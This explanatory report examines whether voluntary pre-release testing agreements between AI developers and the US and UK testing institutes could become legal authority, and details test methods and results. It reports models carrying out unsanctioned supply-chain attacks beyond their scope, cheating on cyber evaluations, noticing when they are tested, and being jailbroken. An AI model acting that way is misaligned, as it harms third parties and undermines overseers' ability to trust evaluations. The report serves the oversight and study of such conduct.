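# Whether voluntary pre-deployment testing agreements with AI developers harden into legal authority

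## Government testing of AI models and the forms legal authority can take

Since 2024, leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have signed voluntary agreements that let government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom test their most capable models before release. No statute in either country requires a developer to sign, to hand over a model or to act on what the testers find. These agreements may be an early stage of regulation or a substitute for it.

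### Frontier models and what testers look for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to highly capable models whose abilities could severely threaten public safety. Legislators need a measurable criterion, and California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses some risky ones.

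*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the capabilities of frontier models as hard to predict before development and not always apparent immediately afterward. Developers therefore still have to find out what a model can do after they train it. Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model's capabilities and safeguards before customers or the public can use it. Developers do this themselves, and the agreements add a government tester.

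Britain's AI Security Institute looks mainly at cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, the abilities of autonomous agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and the strength of safeguards. In a cyber test, the model typically gets a simulated computer network and a goal, and the testers record how far it gets without help. One such test, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company with sensitive research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute took five months to design, build and secure the network, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours. The network had no human defenders, which made the task easier than a real attack, but the institute calls the result a minimum because it suspects the models can do more than it has reported.

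One worry is that a model could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped prepare, says that several developers could not rule this out from their own tests in 2025 and released their models with extra safeguards. These safeguards are refusals and filters meant to stop a model from helping, but users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps.

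Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is the more speculative concern. The report's experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this, but they worked from evidence published before December 2025. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on) in simulations, and more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such misbehaviour in a simulation falls far short of loss of control, but a government would presumably want to know about it before the model goes on sale.

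The timing of tests matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but attackers may have used it for weeks by then. Early results also give a government time to prepare defences and a developer time to fix problems. Governments have reason to want their own results because developers have incentives to withhold important information and competition pushes them to prioritise speed.

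A clean result in a pre-deployment test is limited evidence that a model is safe. The report's experts warn that test performance does not reliably predict risk in real use, and that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. techUK (2024), a British trade association, explained that the institute's evaluations are meant to warn of risks, not to label a system "safe" or "unsafe". This caution is scientifically sound, but it makes the tests harder to turn into law, because a regulator that grants or refuses permission needs something like a pass mark.

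### The two testing institutes

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which the department set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came into use in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the words "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).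 The centre's official tasks hardly changed with this latest renaming. The list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* matches the later one in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* almost word for word, and both include voluntary agreements with developers.

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, including weapons development, cyber-attacks and crime. In July 2026 the prime minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government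 changes*. UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US centre has $10 million, which the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts at about an eighth of the British budget.

### What a memorandum of understanding is

The first US agreements and the British ones are memorandums of understanding, which are written statements of what two parties intend to do together. For example, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) runs for 36 months, and one of its aims is to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. Under its general terms, the document is "voluntary, not legally binding", involves no financial commitment, and gives the company no advantage or disadvantage in competitions for government contracts. The UK government's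 *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* has much the same disclaimer. A memorandum of understanding can contain enforceable clauses despite its title, because courts look at whether the parties meant to bind themselves. An express disclaimer leaves little room to argue that they did, but the same parties can still sign a separate binding contract, for instance on confidentiality.

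Suppose a developer decides, a week before launch, not to give the government its model for testing. Under a memorandum like Google DeepMind's, the government can protest, and relations may worsen, but it has no grounds to sue. It could sue under a contract, because courts enforce contracts, usually by awarding damages, but the developer would first have had to agree to the contract.

A public authority makes a regulation under powers from the legislature, and the regulation binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company has agreed to testing. A company that refuses faces a penalty. A licence gives the government more leverage than a regulation because the activity is unlawful without permission, which the regulator grants to those who meet its conditions. If testing were a condition, a developer that refused it would have no right to launch.

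### Four things a law can supply

Hardening is the change from access that developers consent to give to access or control based on law. It can happen piecemeal, because a law can provide any of four things.

1. A statutory basis is an act of the legislature that establishes the institute and its tasks. The US aviation regulator, for example, owes its existence to an act that Congress passed in 1958.
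2. A duty of access is a legal obligation on developers to give the government a model for testing. In the same way, a company that applies to sell a new medicine in the United States must supply samples if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for them.
3. A power to compel is an authority's legal power to demand access from an unwilling developer, with penalties behind it. A drug manufacturer that turns FDA inspectors away from its factory commits an offence.
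4. A power over release is legal power to delay, condition or forbid the release of a model. No airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the aviation regulator has certified the design.

The testing agreements provide none of these forms of legal authority. Governments created and renamed both institutes by executive decision, and moved the British one to another department the same way.

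Older regulators show that an agency can have some of the four without the others. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, has a statute and can subpoena evidence, but it cannot ground an aircraft or force anyone to adopt its recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets binding standards, but American carmakers certify their own cars and sell them without its prior approval. Its strongest power is to order a recall afterwards. In AI, California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the law gives nobody authority over deployment. Conversely, a government might try to hold back a model under a trade or emergency law written for other purposes, while its testing institute still had no statute.

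Power over release would change the most, because it would shift the burden of proof to the developer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for rules that require a company to demonstrate safety before it may market a product, and takes aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models. A government could require approval for training a model, publishing its weights or opening paid access through the developer's servers. Nuclear law already requires both a construction permit and an operating licence. Under the testing agreements, the burden is on government testers to find danger, and the developer decides what to do about anything they find.

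### Two claims about where the agreements lead

Observers disagree about whether voluntary testing agreements lead to law. Some argue that they do, because a workable testing rule requires tests, secure facilities and people who know how to run the tests, and agreements let a government acquire these before it has any legal power. UK AISI says that its evaluation suites took thousands of hours to build. On this view, developers also get used to handing over their models, and when legislators act, they can write existing practice into a statute. That would require little change from the signatories and would bind the competitors who stayed out.

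*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a sequence of this kind. Companies would first share the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies, such as the government institutes, would then also run tests, with structured access to the models. Eventually, regulators would decide whether to authorise release, and could require more tests, more safeguards or further training if the results fell short. The paper gives no evidence that one stage leads to the next.

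The rival claim is that the agreements substitute for law. On this view, relying on consent makes oversight depend on the goodwill of the developers and of whichever government is in office. It also takes pressure off legislators, who can point to testing that already happens. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* supports the part about dependence. Of the governance arrangements it compares, frontier developers' voluntary commitments have both the widest capability gap between overseer and overseen and the weakest institutional design. The paper, written in April 2026, also states that no institution can compel a developer to change, delay or withdraw a release. That is no longer true everywhere, because the European Union's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August, but the testing agreements still confer no such power.

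The Associated Press found a similar weakness in the private evaluation firms that Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted, since the companies can limit the firms' access or stop using them. Neither source shows that voluntary testing makes a law less likely. Showing that would require an example of a minister, legislator or company opposing a bill by arguing that the agreements made it unnecessary.

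If the agreements are a precursor to legislation, bills would likely copy their terms, including access before release, access to versions of a model with the safeguards removed, and testing in classified settings. The bills would also name the existing institutes as testers, and companies that have signed would likely accept a legal duty that also binds their rivals. If the agreements are a substitute for legislation, officials and companies would likely cite them as a reason not to legislate, and access would shrink when either side lost interest. Any laws that did pass would likely take their wording from elsewhere, perhaps from product safety law, and draw little on what the institutes learned.

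Some events would fit either claim. If Congress gave the US centre a statute and a budget but left access voluntary, supporters of the precursor claim could call that a first step, and their opponents could reply that voluntary access had become permanent. A statutory basis is weak evidence that a duty of access will follow, so the four forms need separate scores. OpenAI's 2026 request that policymakers give the centre more money and backing is also weak evidence, because a better-funded voluntary tester would not restrict what OpenAI can do. Its support for a compulsory tester would be much stronger evidence.

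The centre's task list is also ambiguous. It includes testing AI models, but also guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The body gathering the expertise that a testing law would need is therefore instructed to resist some foreign laws, though this does not show what Congress might do at home.

A law that follows voluntary testing agreements may have been prompted by an accident or by another country's legislation instead. The wording of the bill and the reasons its supporters and opponents give are better evidence of the agreements' influence than the order of events. This evidence may show that the agreements affected different powers in different ways. For example, a legislature could copy the agreements' access terms into a legal duty and, in the same debate, cite the success of voluntary testing as its reason to refuse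 any power over release.

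## What the agreements say and how a test is run

No full text of any US testing agreement appears to be public, either through the US centre, the companies or a Freedom of Information Act request. Outsiders know the terms only from short announcements, which omit most of what a lawyer would check first. More is public about the testing itself, because OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI have each described how they work together.

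### The US agreements

The August 2024 memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic set up a framework for the AI Safety Institute to get access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST. The parties would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

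According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, 16 companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but the new agreements went further because they let government staff examine the models.

SC Media reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement on "pre-release testing of our future models" and said it was important for this to happen at the national level. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* took this as a dig at SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI had criticised in a letter to state legislators. Unlike the memorandum, the bill carried penalties. Altman's remark is an early hint that a signatory might prefer an agreement to a law, but he did not argue that the agreement made the bill unnecessary.

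The Trump administration kept both agreements but changed them. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 policy programme. It does not say which clauses changed.

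The May announcement has more detail than the 2024 one. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. The agreements support testing in classified environments and cover assessment after release. The purposes NIST lists include "voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear understanding of the state of international AI competition, whereas the 2024 announcement mostly discussed safety. These differences could reflect a new administration's vocabulary more than new terms, since the 2024 memorandums may already have allowed tests without safeguards.

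Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, described her company's agreement as joint work to test its frontier models, assess safeguards and help reduce risks to national security and large-scale public safety (Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted every major US frontier lab as a participant after the three additions, although Meta appears in neither announcement.

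### The British agreements

British testing started earlier and with less paperwork. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing. That June it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the US institute, which did not yet have an agreement with Anthropic. The two institutes had agreed in a memorandum signed that April to develop tests together and share information (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*).

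The later British documents vary in how directly they deal with testing. The "priority technical access" in Google DeepMind's memorandum does not by itself set a date or guarantee access before release. Microsoft's British agreement, which UK AISI announced on the same day as the American one, deals with testing much more directly.

| Developer | Agreement with the US centre | Arrangement with the UK |
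|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated; access to major new models before and after release | Government memorandum on AI opportunities; continuing voluntary tests of safeguards |
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated; same announced terms as OpenAI's | Agreement with UK AISI; continuing voluntary tests of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026; pre-deployment evaluations and research | Government memorandum with "priority technical access"; research memorandum with UK AISI, December 2025 |
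| Microsoft | May 2026; pre-deployment evaluations and research | May 2026 partnership on high-risk capabilities, safeguard testing and societal resilience |
| xAI | May 2026; pre-deployment evaluations and research | None among UK AISI's announcements |

### The course of a test

A test begins when a developer tells the government that a model is coming. The developer decides when to do this, since it alone knows its release plans. It also decides first whether a model counts as "major" and "new", because the 2024 announcement defines neither word. Companies can treat similar cases differently. Anthropic gave both institutes early access to the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.1, an incremental update, but in 2026 it kept another one, Mythos 5.1, out of British pre-release testing (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). In summer 2026 the White House added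 some structure with a framework, also voluntary, for testing models' hacking abilities, which Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported as final that August.

The developer next chooses which version of the model to give testers. Ordinary customers get a model with its refusals and filters (classifiers) in place, and the company can ban users who keep triggering them. A tester who gets only this version can learn whether the safeguards hold, but not what the model could do if they failed. To let testers measure that, developers supply "helpful-only" variants, which lack some of the safeguards and answer questions that the public version would refuse.

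UK AISI got much more than this when it examined OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, internal policy guidance and the written-out reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that the testers could study the others, and disabled its system for banning accounts.

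Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar approach with both institutes. The company gave them model versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. The testers could also see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave each exchange. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. An outside attacker would have none of this access. It helps testers find flaws faster, but it also means that some of those flaws would be hard for anyone else to find.

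None of the announcements sets a minimum testing period, so the time available depends on when the developer hands over the model and when it wants to launch. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards ran from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. Anthropic and its testers were in touch daily during critical phases. Both companies concluded that ongoing collaboration can find deeper problems than a single evaluation before launch.

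Newer models also take longer to test. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, UK AISI's simulated company network, was 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI has found that raising the cap on a model's computing use changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A developer that allows only a few days of testing could therefore get a lower estimate of its model's abilities than one that allows several weeks, even if the models are equally capable.

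The testers decide what to look for and how, within the access they have. Under its current task list, the US centre is to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST has the centre lead unclassified evaluations only, and expects it to work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Some tests need secret information, for example to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct.

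Officials from these agencies can take part in evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts that the centre convenes. Nothing in the May 2026 announcement suggests that the taskforce can approve or reject a model. The announcement also leaves open who decides whether a test is classified and how much of a classified result the developer can see.

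Testers report their results to the developer, which decides what to do. In the work on biological misuse, UK AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tried again. OpenAI also built special configurations for the next round when the results showed they were needed. This is close to how a company works with a consultant it trusts. The government can argue for a fix but cannot legally require one, so the phrase "voluntary product improvements" in the May announcement is accurate.

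The two countries differ most in what they publish. UK AISI issues reports on named commercial models. The US centre's recent published assessments cover Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro (on NIST's list of recent work) and GLM-5.2, which it can download without anyone's consent. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) referred readers to the companies' own blogs for details of the centre's findings about them. The centre has since stopped publishing research, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

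A developer can also publish first. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (the developer's account of the model's tests and risks) covered independent findings of simulated supply-chain attacks weeks before UK AISI's post. The security company Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left those findings out. None of the announced terms settles whether a developer may review or delay a government report.

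### Results of the tests

The US agreements led to working access to a model from each of the two American signatories in under four months. The two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The number is respectable for a small office but hard to interpret, because NIST counts assessments done before and after release together and gives no breakdown by company or model. The total also does not show how often developers changed anything as a result.

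The best public evidence of changes comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described what the institutes had found. CAISI had examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. In certain circumstances, the flaws would have let a skilled attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

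CAISI used early access to learn how the product was built, and then attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. Early access probably helped, but users were exposed to the flaws until they were fixed. This makes the case better evidence for post-release testing than for pre-deployment testing, although it is sometimes counted as a success for the latter. The agreements cover both, but post-release testing gets less attention.

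UK AISI's work on biological misuse led to changes before release. Its testers filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught and banned a real attacker. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard testing, so the institute was one contributor among several.

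Anthropic had both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after deployment, and found several kinds of weakness. Anthropic patched some individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the whole safeguard system, because the same underlying problem would have allowed other attacks. The government testers had no legal power to require this redesign.

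The companies that the institutes tested wrote these accounts, and they have little reason to publicise weaknesses they chose not to fix. However, both institutes endorsed the posts, and the fixes are specific enough to be credible. The accounts show that testing can improve safeguards when the developer wants it to, but not what happens when a fix would be expensive or delay a launch.

The British results from 2026 are more independent because UK AISI wrote them up itself. AISI measures hacking ability partly with a set of 95 narrow tasks in four levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4 (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network,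 succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour as well as its ability. In several earlier incidents, AI agents had attacked real targets during cyber evaluations, and AISI wanted to know whether the new model would do the same. It ran the test in Petri before the model's public release. Petri uses language models to simulate the entire computer environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real system. The testers asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that they also turned off the classifiers that normally block attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

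GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target 29.2% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 never did. The testers then rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its own judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

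The main weakness of this test is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. UK AISI still thought it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, partly because real incidents had already occurred. It also noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. OpenAI released the model. The 29.2% figure gave the British government reason for concern, but it did not give the government power to set conditions on the release.

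UK AISI published the Zero Energy results in December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The network imitates a company with separate corporate, management and research systems, and its designers planted no route in. Each model started with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished (an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short), while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the five-hour solution that The Straits Times described was much faster than usual.

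The result has other limits besides the missing human defenders. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, some Windows protections. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, so few real organisations resemble it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on cyber defence, called the result a significant step up but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. His agency used the result to urge British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A government needs no authority over the developer to issue such a warning, and warnings may be the most dependable benefit of voluntary testing.

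### Skills, methods and norms

The results support one part of the claim that voluntary agreements help prepare for law, because the institutes now have people who can do this work. CAISI's findings on ChatGPT Agent required knowledge of both conventional cybersecurity and machine learning, and the British work on biological misuse required biology specialists who could also attack AI safeguards. UK AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. A new regulator would struggle to hire such a team in the months between a law's passage and its first deadline.

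Many of the methods are reusable. UK AISI has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which a regulator or another country's institute could adopt. In the United States, the centre and the company Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which would matter even more if a legal decision depended on the score. The US centre has also agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI systems during procurement,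 when the government can still decline to buy.

The methods are less ready for decisions that a company could challenge in court. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AI agents also took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during what the institute called a routine cyber evaluation. Its later investigation dealt with a supply-chain attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute disclosed the incident and has since changed its security arrangements. Together with the setup error in Zero Energy, the incident suggests that the institute is a capable research body still working out how to run its tests safely. Researchers can publish a flawed result with caveats, but a regulator that blocked a product because of one would probably face a lawsuit.

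Norms are harder to judge than skills. The number of US signatories rose from two to five between August 2024 and May 2026, and testing continued through a change of administration that many expected to end it. Developers also now fairly normally give government testers models without safeguards, which are sensitive to share. But the three new agreements came one day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory review of models before release, and Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear how the agreements and a mandatory review would interact. The companies had presumably been negotiating for longer than a day, so the reports alone cannot explain the agreements. Still, a company that signs while the government is considering stricter rules may be trying to show that compulsion is unnecessary, rather than accepting testing as a norm.

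Developers have become used to giving government testers access and fixing at least some of the problems they find. No similar norm has developed for delaying a launch because of a government test result, or for letting the government publish whatever it finds.

UK AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, and that it hoped to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Such standards are a plausible step from voluntary testing towards legal authority, since legislators often write existing standards into law, though standards can also remain voluntary for decades.

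### What the announced terms leave out

A legislator who copied the announced terms of the US agreements into a statute would still have to write most of the difficult provisions. On the public evidence, the agreements do not give the government:

- notice of every frontier model, or a say in which models count as "major";
- access to models that a developer uses internally and has no plans to release, although UK AISI warned in October 2026 that risks now emerge during development itself;
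- a minimum period for testing, or a right to finish before launch;
- a right to a version without safeguards, which developers supply often but at their own discretion;
- a commitment from the developer to fix what testers find, or to report what it did about it;
- a right to publish results without the developer's agreement;
- a way to delay a release, or to penalise a developer that withholds a model;
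- any hold over developers that have not signed.

The unpublished texts may fill some of these gaps, most likely those on notice, confidentiality and the handling of publications, because two organisations that exchange trade secrets and details of security flaws would normally want rules on these matters. The texts are much less likely to include a power over release, since the US centre calls the agreements voluntary.

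## How either side can reduce or end access

A developer can give government testers less than they need without leaving a testing agreement, because the announced terms don't specify when it must provide a model, in what form, or for how long. A government can weaken the same arrangement by replacing its institute's leaders or stopping them from publishing. Both have happened, but the evidence about governments is better because the press is more likely to report a director's removal than a model's late delivery.

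### Thin compliance by developers

The best-documented way to reduce access is to deliver it late. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had still not given UK AISI pre-release access, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Company insiders told Politico they feared setting a precedent that might lead other governments to ask for the same access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked the idea of pre-deployment testing but thought it very hard to implement.

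The companies had practical complaints too. According to a Financial Times report from February 2024, they wanted to know which tests UK AISI would run, how long these would take and what would happen if it found a risk. Those were fair questions for a body only a few months old. The problem with Anthropic ended quickly, since UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. The episode looks more like a slow start than bad faith, but the Bletchley promise gave the institute no deadline it could enforce.

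A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to attribute to inexperience. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025, describing the release as "experimental", and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Time magazine reported that UK AISI had received the model only after the public release. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. That reply would be consistent with UK AISI testing the model only after its release.

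The Seoul commitments were vague enough for both sides to claim to be right. They ask companies to explain how governments take part in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company can honour the commitments without giving any government a model before launch. The "experimental" label is the more serious problem, because if a developer can release a model to the public and say it has not yet deployed it, a promise of pre-deployment testing has no fixed deadline. The parliamentarians therefore asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it.

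After two years of working with UK AISI, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of British testing entirely, rather than just providing it late. An incremental update may add little risk, and testing every one would take staff time the institute could spend on bigger changes, but nobody outside the company could check that judgement before the launch.

A developer can also deliver on time but leave only a short window for testing. In the clearest example, which involves private testers, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, said it had tested OpenAI's o3 for a relatively short time and only with simple supporting software. It expected that the model would have performed better with more effort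 from testers. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, so a shorter testing period does not prove that a developer is evading scrutiny. The US and British government institutes also said they had limited time and resources for their joint evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

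The same Financial Times report described tests on earlier versions of a model rather than the version OpenAI released. Developers keep improving a model until shortly before launch, so a tester who starts early has to test an unfinished version. A former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to release a model that differed from the one tested, while OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. Outsiders have no way to check OpenAI's claim. A government tester could ask for a short second round of tests on the final model, but none of the announced terms gives it a right to one.

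Testers can get the right model and still lack tools or information. A model that cannot run commands or search the web will do badly on a hacking task, and a cap on the number of queries limits how many attacks a tester can try against its safeguards. Testers who cannot see the model's written-out reasoning will also find it harder to tell whether it failed a task or deliberately held back. The published accounts of government testing give little reason to think this has been a problem so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied internal documents and special configurations for the safeguard tests of 2025. But both companies chose to describe those tests, and a less helpful developer would have had no reason to do so.

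Finally, a developer can choose not to mention what the testers found. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, for example, left out the simulated supply-chain attacks that its system card covered. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the developers' documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI but none by CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that UK AISI was better at the work. But CAISI's findings could also have been classified, or the companies could have omitted them, and the documents alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

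A government that suspects a developer of complying only minimally has few good responses. It can complain in public, but it will want access to the developer's next model in a few months, and a company caught off guard by the criticism may be slower to provide it. This probably makes the testing institutes more tactful than a regulator would need to be. It may also explain why the best-known complaints came from journalists and parliamentarians.

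### Developers and models outside the agreements

Some developers never consented to testing. Besides Meta, these include the Chinese developers, none of which has an announced agreement with the US centre. If such a company keeps its weights private, government testers can use its public product like any customer, but only after launch and with the safeguards on.

Open-weight models are easier to test because CAISI can run them on its own computers for as long as it likes, remove the safeguards and publish the results without anyone's permission. In September 2025 it reported that one of DeepSeek's models had complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Two months later it evaluated a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called the model the most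 capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

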